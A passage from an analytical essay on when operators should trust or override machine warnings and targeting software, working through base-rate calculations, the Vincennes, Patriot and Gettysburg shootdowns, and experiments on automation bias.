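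They also draw a conclusion from small attacks that seems to contradict Petrov's. In their analysis, no achievable false-alarm rate could justify a launch on warning if the retaliation might be any size, but a launch could be rational if satellites confirmed that only ten missiles were coming. The difference is that they treat the number as confirmed, so it affects only the stakes, whereas for Petrov it was part of the doubtful report.

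### The value of waiting

The threshold applies if the operator must decide now. Often more evidence is coming, and the operator can wait for it instead of striking or refusing. Suppose a conclusive check is coming, and waiting for it would forfeit a tenth of G if the attack is real. Striking at once is then better than waiting only if p exceeds L / (L + 0.1G). If L is nine times G, this raises the threshold from 90 per cent to about 99 per cent. The threshold is higher still if waiting would forfeit less.

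In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) built a fuller model for an intelligence analyst who must repeatedly choose between alerting a leader and waiting for another signal. The choice depends on how far future signals could change the probabilities and on how much time the planned response needs, since an alert that comes too late for the response counts as a missed one. They tested the model on the weeks before Pearl Harbor in 1941, when analysts misread the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which carried considerable information about an attack.

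The absence of a signal helps distinguish a false alarm from a real attack only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Petrov's radars were equally likely to be blank in both cases until warheads could have come into their view, so the likelihood ratio was 1. After that, a blank screen would have been strong evidence of a false alarm.

How much waiting helps depends mostly on where the missile seems to come from. Barrett and colleagues assume that checking a low-level alarm takes about three and a half minutes on average. Their central estimates are that, in a crisis, an American president would have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to a land-based missile and about three minutes for one launched from a submarine. On those figures, about 3 in 1,000 alarms would remain unexplained when time ran out if the missile seemed to be land-based, compared with about 4 in 10 if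 it seemed to come from a submarine. In their model, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median yearly risk of a mistaken launch from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

### Reviewing a thousand targets

In target nomination, the base rate of correct identifications is high because the software has already sorted the data. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 nominations identify the target correctly and 100 do not. A strike on a correctly identified target could still be unlawful, for instance because of the people nearby.

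If a reviewer checks 900 right nominations and 100 wrong ones, and stops half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, the reviewer approves 855 right targets and 50 wrong ones. About one in eighteen of the 905 approvals is then an error, and 45 of the 95 refusals are mistaken.

The reviewer's refusals are worthwhile if L is nine times G, even though nearly half of them are mistaken. Approving everything would then achieve nothing on balance, since the harm of 100 wrong strikes would equal the benefit of 900 right ones. With the reviewer, the benefit of the 855 right strikes exceeds the harm of the 50 wrong ones by 405 times G. The nominations the reviewer stopped had only a 47 per cent chance of being right, far below the 90 per cent threshold.

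If the machine improves so that 990 of its 1,000 nominations are right, the same reviewer stops 5 wrong ones and about 50 right ones. More than nine in ten refusals are then mistakes, and the result is slightly worse than approving the whole list.

The comparison also overstates the reviewer's ability, because it assumes that the better machine's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with face recognition. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of similar faces, most of which commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted under 10 per cent of the false matches made at the software's looser settings, but over 20 per cent of those made at the strictest settings, where the software makes fewer but more convincing errors.

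The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, perhaps partly because nine of the twelve pairs each person saw were false. They had clear photographs and did not know what the software had decided. A targeting officer usually has neither advantage. Still, a reviewer with the volunteers' error rates would do about as well on the first list of 1,000 as the reviewer in the example, catching about 79 of the wrong nominations and rejecting about 300 of the right ones. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on L and G.

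The figure of 900 in 1,000 is close to one reported from Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, officers knew that Lavender misidentified people in approximately 10 per cent of cases, even by its own lax criteria. The Israeli military says that the system's data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). But nobody can work out the final error rate without knowing how many of the wrong names those people catch, and the military's statement doesn't include that number.

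### What the operator does not know

The examples assume that the operator knows every error rate, but in practice operators seldom do. No early-warning system has faced a real nuclear attack, so engineers can only estimate detection rates. Very low false-alarm rates are almost as hard to establish. A system that gives a false alarm one night in 10,000 has about an even chance of running for twenty years without one. Its owners might then assume a rate of one in 100,000 and, after an alarm, judge an attack 72 per cent likely when the true chance was 21 per cent.

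*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, calls such probabilities "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. The base rate of attack also rests on little evidence. Nuño and Standley wanted operators to train for surprise attack, but a reply in War on the Rocks objects that the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review assumed the threat of such an attack without proving it. The lack of past attacks doesn't disprove the threat either. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War's base rate of zero reflected successful de-escalation rather than low risk.

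The confidence a machine displays does not measure how often it is wrong. Petrov's system gave its false report the highest rating. For targeting software, someone could in principle check past strikes to measure the errors and then correct the model. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone was correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

Operators may know even less about whether their sources are independent. In the first early-warning example, a warning from a second, equally good sensor would raise the chance of attack from 2.5 to 96 per cent if the two sensors' errors had separate causes. If both sensors feed the same faulty computer, the second warning adds no information. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) warns of the same problem in its notes on a 1987 study of nuclear command.

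NORAD once treated political tension as a sensor. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, it gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and took positive signs from any two as grounds for high confidence. A crisis does raise the base rate, and an operator should allow for that. But if it raised the risk to 1 in 1,000 a night, about 36 times the normal level, one alarm from the first machine would mean a 49 per cent chance of attack, not the 96 per cent that a second sensor would give. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat a sensor's unexplained failure as a sign of attack.

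Shared errors are harder to see in software that combines thousands of facts about a person. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. If any fifteen matches are enough to flag someone, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, even though fifteen matches sound damning. That calculation assumes the attributes are unrelated. If several of them come from one borrowed phone or one shared address, fifteen matches may amount to only three or four separate facts.

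### Signs that justify doubt

An operator who lacks the error rates can still ask of each piece of evidence whether it is likelier if the machine is wrong. Several signs pass that test:

- The report doesn't look like the event it describes, as with five missiles in place of a massive strike, or its details keep changing.
- A different kind of sensor shows nothing, after enough time for it to have seen a real attack.
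- Something known to cause false reports is present. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions. New or recently altered software belongs here too.
- The supporting sources turn out to depend on one sensor, one informant or one database.
- The operator can see something specific that contradicts the report, such as a farmer unloading hay from a supposed rocket launcher.

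An equipment check that finds no fault is weaker evidence than it seems that the machine is right, because software can misread a signal even when every component works. Petrov's crew checked their equipment and found no fault.

The horror of a wrong strike belongs in L, the loss from striking wrongly, and can raise the threshold for firing as high as the stakes require. It is not evidence that the machine is wrong. An operator who also lets it lower p, the estimated probability that the target is an attacker, counts it twice and may hold fire on an attacker whom the evidence had identified well enough to justify a strike.

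## Air defence crews who overrode wrongly or did not override

The false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 killed nobody, but air defence crews, who work from similar evidence in less time, have made some fatal mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was diving at them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had classified as missiles. Writers on automation tend to say that the Patriot crews believed a machine that was wrong, and that account holds up well. Their usual account of the Vincennes, that its crew disbelieved a machine that was right, needs correcting.

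### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 6.47 GMT an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its course took it almost directly over the cruiser. Two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner about seven minutes after the ship's radar picked it up, killing all 290 people on board.

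The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's system of radars, computers and displays.

| Time (GMT) | What the Aegis data showed | What people on the Vincennes did |
|---|---|---|
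| 6.47 | A new track over Bandar Abbas at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6.50 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, 34 nautical miles away | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter, and a colleague puts that label on the large display |
| 6.51 | Climbing past 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Another officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
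| 6.52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 6.53 | Climbing past 11,000 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 6.54 | 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds into the minute |

The F-14 label came from a real signal attached to the wrong aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar's query with a code. Any aircraft can use Mode III codes, but the crew associated one Mode II code with Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent only a Mode III code. However, the operator querying it had left his equipment's range setting on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so he was still receiving replies from the airfield after the airliner had left. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered.

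Checking the published airline schedule could have caught the mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look up the flight there, but the sailor did not find it, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai kept different times, and the flight was late.

Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. They came mainly from a petty officer who was sure the aircraft was an F-14. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what he expects. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. One supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

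### What Aegis had identified

The Navy's investigation does not support a common account, repeated by Kahn and colleagues, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still a matter for human judgment.

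People entered the labels on the track. The operator who entered "unknown, assumed enemy" was following a task-force order that applied to all tracks from Iran. General George Crist of Central Command later had that order corrected. The F-14 label that Rogers saw on the large display was his own crew's opinion.

Aegis did have accurate data that pointed away from an attack. The transponder code was weak evidence, because a fighter can send a Mode III code too. The steady climb was better evidence, but it was easy to miss because the large displays did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, the crew had to read its altitude on a console at least twice. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the system's data alone, he "might not have engaged".

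The machine had not identified the aircraft, so the crew had no machine identification to reject. The adviser on whom Rogers depended did not check the console in front of him, so he did not knowingly reject the altitude reading. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew and considered reliable. The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew trusted one machine reading that an operator had misapplied, then trusted each other over a second reading that was correct.

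The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether an accurate altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems better supported to me. Rogers had already declined his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to suggest it was a fighter. A captain still looking for confirmation would probably have found it in a report that the aircraft was diving towards his ship.

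Rogers also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark, after which commanders received clearer authority to fire first. But the Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, which made it more likely that an approaching aircraft was an airliner. The failure lay mostly in the information Rogers received, because even with so many airliners about, someone who believed all of it could reasonably have put the chance of an attack above the 50 per cent threshold for equal losses.

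### The frigate that saw it differently

The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had noticed the aircraft rising slowly. He jumped up and told both Rogers and the adviser, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The task force commander in Bahrain agreed to the engagement provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no time to verify what the Vincennes told him.

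Doubt was greater on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, which shared data with the Vincennes and had its own radar contact with the aircraft. Her captain, David Carlson, recalled in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* that he told his watch the aircraft was not a threat. It was slow and climbing and emitted no radar signals, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. Carlson was astonished to hear that Rogers intended to fire, but then began to doubt himself. He thought Rogers "must know something I don't know," because Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team.

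Some of Carlson's crew had better evidence than he did. According to Fogarty's timeline, a sailor on the Sides read the transponder code at 6.51 and judged that it belonged to an airliner carrying pilgrims. A shipmate remembered that the two of them reported this to the officer running the watch, who did not remember hearing it. For about three minutes, Carlson thought the aircraft harmless and these sailors had worked out what it was, but he says he learned of their conclusion only after the missiles had hit.

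Carlson later said, "this is where I take some responsibility for this mess". He thought that if he had pushed for a re-evaluation, and if his sailors had come forward, he might have gone back to Rogers and told him the aircraft looked like an airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* describes a magazine article in which he criticised the cruiser for its aggressiveness, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account of his own failure reflects badly on him, which is a reason to believe it.

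It is hard to know whether a call would have worked. By then most of the watch on the Vincennes believed the aircraft was an F-14, and Rogers might have acknowledged Carlson too without acting on what he said. But the Sides had a different radar and crew, so its altitude reading would not have shared the errors made on the Vincennes. The reports of a descent reached Rogers only in the last 20 or 30 seconds before he decided. If Carlson had already told him that the aircraft was climbing, Rogers would have had reason to question those reports.

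Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, found no negligence in the shootdown and planned no discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci had the only administrative censure withdrawn. The first public account also repeated the crew's mistaken belief, with Crowe saying that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

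### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the machine itself misclassified the aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the system had identified friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a tactical ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy one.

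The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what they believed was an anti-radiation missile aimed at them. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its path met the system's criteria for such a missile. The board considered those criteria far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might use. The Tornado's transponder did not reply to the battery's query, probably because of a power failure. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

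The missing reply should have worried the crew less than it did. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the military identification system, had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The battery also had few other sources of information. Data links between air defence systems were so limited that a Patriot crew could be "very much alone", and even the connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

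The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and noted that the Army trained operators to trust the software. SpaceNews summarised this as Patriot having had too much autonomy. The design was meant for a heavy missile attack, in which a crew that questioned each track would soon have fallen behind. But in Iraq, Patriot had nine missiles to engage, among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

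Those numbers reflect the same base-rate problem as the false missile alarms. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is only about one in every 20,000. But there were just nine real missiles to engage, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements.

General distrust of the system would not have helped. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that refused every engagement would have saved three aircrew but let nine missiles through. The crews needed a way to tell the two bad classifications from the nine good ones. The board wanted operators to have more control over the battery, along with better identification equipment, better links to other sensors and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Without the other measures, an isolated crew with more control would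 only have had to guess more often.

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who wrote the 2017 CNAS account of Patriot, studied the crews after these shootdowns. He argues that automation had turned them from operators into supervisors, a job that people do badly. A supervisor watches a system that is nearly always right, sometimes for hours, and must then recognise a rare error and intervene within seconds. In his view, this takes more expertise than running the system by hand, although armies often assume it takes less. The next section covers experiments on automation bias that test part of this claim.

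The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions no operator who questioned either classification. The full report is not public, so this omission is only weak evidence that nobody did. But the board describes an unreliable identification system, few outside sources and training that favoured the machine, so an operator would have had little to support an objection.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

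Air defence crews still make this kind of mistake. On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 while escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier group had arrived seven days earlier and had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen only hours before. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

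F/A-18s were returning to the carrier from a mission over Yemen when the Gettysburg's crew mistook two of them for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet as or after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Nobody suffered a major injury.

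The Navy released its findings a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found a rapid series of missteps and a longer history of rushed training and failed equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called the shootdown preventable despite the constant threat of attack.

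The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. Air Force Times reports that by the time commanders recognised the danger, it was too late for the call to prevent the shootdown. The case shows that having a code word is not enough, because someone must also recognise the problem in time to use it. The late call does not establish whether anyone on watch had doubted the identification earlier and gone unheard, so the case can't be used as an example of a crew ignoring a dissenter.

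### Speaking up

Most of the people in these control rooms could not have vetoed a shot. On the Vincennes, only the captain and his tactical action officer could authorise the ship's weapons. Others could give them a fact that changed their understanding of the situation. Crist made this point about the air-warfare adviser, who could have seen from a quick look at his console that the aircraft was climbing.

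Crowe defended the crew by arguing that nobody in a battle can double-check every piece of data and that a captain has to rely on his team. That is true of the hundreds of reports a crew makes in an engagement, but Crowe also recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm or reject important reports, such as a loss of altitude, that arrive when the captain is close to firing. On 3 July, that officer would have needed to check only the aircraft's altitude.

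Encouraging people to speak up would not have solved the problem either, because the most insistent voice on the Vincennes was the petty officer who wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. He used every gap on the internal circuit to remind senior officers of the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Fogarty's investigation found that he had stepped in because he thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced. He was junior and worried, and he persisted as people often wish subordinates would in an emergency.

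The officer who suggested a commercial aircraft was right but gave Rogers little he could check. "Possible COMAIR" is only a conclusion, and a busy captain can acknowledge it and move on. The officer could have supported it with a reason that anyone with a console can check, such as "He's at 9,000 feet and climbing." If either man's claim had led someone to read the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, the watch would have known that the aircraft was not diving.

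Even so small an act as speaking up can take moral courage. Carlson would have had to contradict a more senior captain who had better equipment and had just taken tactical control of Carlson's ship. If he had been wrong and the delay had let an F-14 hit the Vincennes, he would have shared the blame. He faced no official consequences for staying silent, since by his own account the investigators did not pursue his part in the incident.

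Carlson had recently seen an objection succeed. On 2 June, a month before the shootdown, Rogers took control of the Sides and ordered her to fall in behind an Iranian warship that was searching a merchant vessel. Carlson was aboard, about to take over from Captain Robert Hattan, who thought the move would provoke the Iranians. Hattan protested over the radio and recommended backing off. Headquarters agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to keep her distance. Hattan held the same rank as Rogers and had more time to object than the three minutes Carlson had before the shootdown. In his memoir, Rogers presents himself as the cautious one on 2 June.

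## What experiments show about yielding to machine advice

David Carlson said he kept quiet aboard the Sides because he had begun to doubt his judgement that the aircraft was harmless. If so, he didn't lack moral courage, unlike a captain who stayed sure of that judgement but kept quiet for the same three minutes for fear of contradicting a senior officer.

Some people accept a machine's wrong recommendation because they believe it is probably right. Others think it is wrong but go along because they fear that refusing could harm their career or reputation. Courage helps only the second group, since the first sees no reason to refuse. Experiments have recorded many cases of people yielding to machines, and most of them seem to have yielded because they believed the machine.

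### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments closest to a lethal decision, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played the operator of an armed drone over twelve sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered, rated their confidence and received a robot's opinion. They could then keep or change their answer before firing a missile or withdrawing.

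The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials. Participants did not know the opinions were random, and they never learned whether their own answers were correct. In a scripted introduction, the robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so nobody could do well by never firing.

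| | First experiment (135 students) | Second experiment (423 adults online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Acted against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their minds.

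Random advice made participants less accurate. In the first experiment, their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time and the robot disagreed regardless of whether they were right, so about 72 per cent of its disagreements were wrong. A participant who ignored it completely would have been no less accurate on average. In the second experiment, people who faced disagreement ended up less accurate than if they had tossed a coin.

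Participants reversed a first answer of "ally" less often than a first answer of "enemy", so the robot's advice stopped strikes more easily than it started them. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. If this carries over to real weapons, people may be less likely to resist a machine when it wrongly labels an attacker harmless than when it wrongly labels a civilian an enemy.

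### Why the participants gave way

After the task, participants rated the robot. Those who thought it more intelligent had changed their identifications and their firing decisions more often. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot's ability and their own at this task on a five-point scale. They gave the robot an average of 3.8, close to "good", and themselves 2.9, just under "fair". The more capable they thought the robot was relative to themselves, the more they yielded.

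Holbrook and colleagues conclude that trust in the robot's competence led people to conform, "rather than (or in addition to)" other motives. The qualification in brackets is needed because participants rated the robot last, when anyone who had just given way several times had a reason to think well of it.

A comparison within the second experiment provides stronger evidence. One group worked with a talking humanoid that reacted to their choices. It thanked people who changed their minds, and when someone withdrew, it could object, "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" Another group worked with a plain machine that explained the task aloud but afterwards only displayed its verdicts in a text box. If people had yielded mainly to avoid an awkward disagreement, the text box should have had much less influence. People yielded in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with the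 plain machine and 67.9 per cent with the humanoid.

The firing decisions support the same conclusion. If many participants had fired, under pressure from the robot, on sites they still identified as civilian, reversals would have been noticeably more common at the firing stage than at the identification stage. They were about four percentage points more common in the first experiment and slightly less common in the second. These totals could hide some participants who acted against their own final answer, but there is little sign that many did.

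The belief was often weak. Participants began with an average confidence of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, those who held out against the robot had started at 66, while those who gave way had started at 49 and finished at 48. In the second experiment, confidence rose slightly, from 50 to 54. Those who gave way seem to have thought the robot was a better guesser than they were, without being at all sure that it had guessed correctly.

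Yielding can be reasonable for someone that unsure. Suppose a participant thinks her answer has a 55 per cent chance of being right and believes the robot is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, Bayes' rule puts the chance that she is right after the robot disagrees at about 34 per cent, so she should switch. With two possible answers and unrelated errors, a person should keep her answer only if it is more likely to be right than her adviser's usually is.

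Her mistake would be to assume the 70 per cent figure without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues remark that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. But a robot that really was right 70 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a typical student about five times in twelve, and this one disagreed six times, so nobody could have told the two apart during the session. "Overtrust" is a fair word for believing in an adviser with no record, but more courage would not have corrected that belief.

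### Identifying aircraft

In the drone task, the evidence disappeared before the robot responded. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave respondents more information to work with. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. Respondents completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after their first answer and could then change that answer.

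The recommendation came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Respondents read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

Respondents changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. They did so more often when the adviser had supposedly finished its testing and when the picture was harder to read. People who had got every practice round right changed 18 per cent of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with over 25 per cent among those who had got none right. This pattern is consistent with people weighing an adviser's credentials against their own.

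Familiarity with AI had a less regular effect. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people confident in AI before they learn its limits. They may be right, but their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so people in the middle were not necessarily the most biased. Few respondents scored near the top, where the estimate is lowest.

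Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main test they used the easier rounds, in which respondents could see everything they needed to answer correctly. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of cases and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

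Both figures probably understate how often the advice misled people who had first answered correctly. They appear to cover every trial with wrong advice, including those in which the respondent had already chosen the same wrong answer and had no reason to change it. The paper does not report the rate among people who began with the right answer. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets scored 77 per cent and civilians 52 per cent, the rates would be roughly 11 per cent for cadets and 35 per cent for civilians. The cadets' advantage may therefore be larger than the published figures suggest.

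The same problem is more serious for the paper's figures on algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These are shares of all the easier trials in which the algorithm gave advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. The advice can have been correct in only about half of those trials, roughly 258 for the cadets, yet the paper counts 229 in which cadets rejected correct advice. That would mean they rejected it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes all the trials in which cadets kept an answer that already matched the advice. The figures therefore cannot support the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias. They also cannot show that the two groups were equally averse, because cadets were probably right more often before seeing the advice and so had fewer errors for it to correct.

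### What made the cadets different

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI account for the cadets' better performance, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part. After they controlled for respondents' group, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The survey did not identify what about the cadets made the difference. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed it, and they took it three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar.

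Cadets did pay more attention than civilians to what they had read about the adviser. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when it had supposedly completed extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while civilians changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. An officer should respond to evidence of reliability in this way, but doing so is safe only if the testing was sound. In the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the claim of testing made cadets more open to influence even though the advice was no more reliable.

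The cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned the other way. Earlier work by Paul Lushenko and others had likewise found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views on its use and oversight. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the cadets were students who had not yet commanded anyone, so the study does not establish how prone serving officers are to automation bias.

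### The thirty-second limit

A finding about time pressure has already been misreported in the debate over military AI. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in the Stanford Daily, said that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

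In the first study, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates its influence, because many of them would have given the obvious but wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had one available solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. The 14-point drop from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points, although half its answers were wrong.

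The second study added the time limit, which was 30 seconds per puzzle. People with the limit followed wrong advice in 72.3 per cent of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot, compared with 74.6 per cent for people without it. The limit made people less likely to follow the chatbot when it was right, but no more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pools three studies and compares only two outcomes: accepting the wrong answer, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Under the time limit, the share of participants who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 points to 6.2 per cent, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent. Most of the change therefore came from people who rejected the machine's answer but had no time to find a better one.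 The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.03 to 9.88.

The distinction matters for lethal decisions because an officer who rejects a wrong target does not have to supply the right one. Withholding the strike is enough. The thirty-second limit had no clear effect on the measure closest to that situation. Haste may still be dangerous in real targeting, where the workload is very different from seven puzzles, but this result is weak evidence for it.

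In a third study, Shaw and Nave did increase resistance by paying participants for each correct answer and telling them at once whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. Because they received both payment and feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed. The feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, something participants in the drone experiments could not learn.

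### Why the rates differ

The aircraft experiments recorded much less yielding than the drone experiments, even among civilians, but the published rates are not directly comparable. In the aircraft experiments, Horowitz and Kahn counted changes as a share of all answers after advice, whereas Holbrook and colleagues counted them only when the robot disagreed. The aircraft advice was equally likely to be correct or incorrect, so it must have contradicted about half of the first answers, regardless of their accuracy. Even if every change followed a contradiction, people yielded to contradictory advice at no more than about twice the published rate.

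| Experiment | What participants had to go on | Gave way when the advice contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | Memory of a photograph | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, adults online | Memory of a photograph | 67% |
| Horowitz and Kahn, nine countries | Shape of wings and tail | At most 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Shape of wings and tail | At most 28% |

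The aircraft figures include advice from human analysts as well as from the algorithm.

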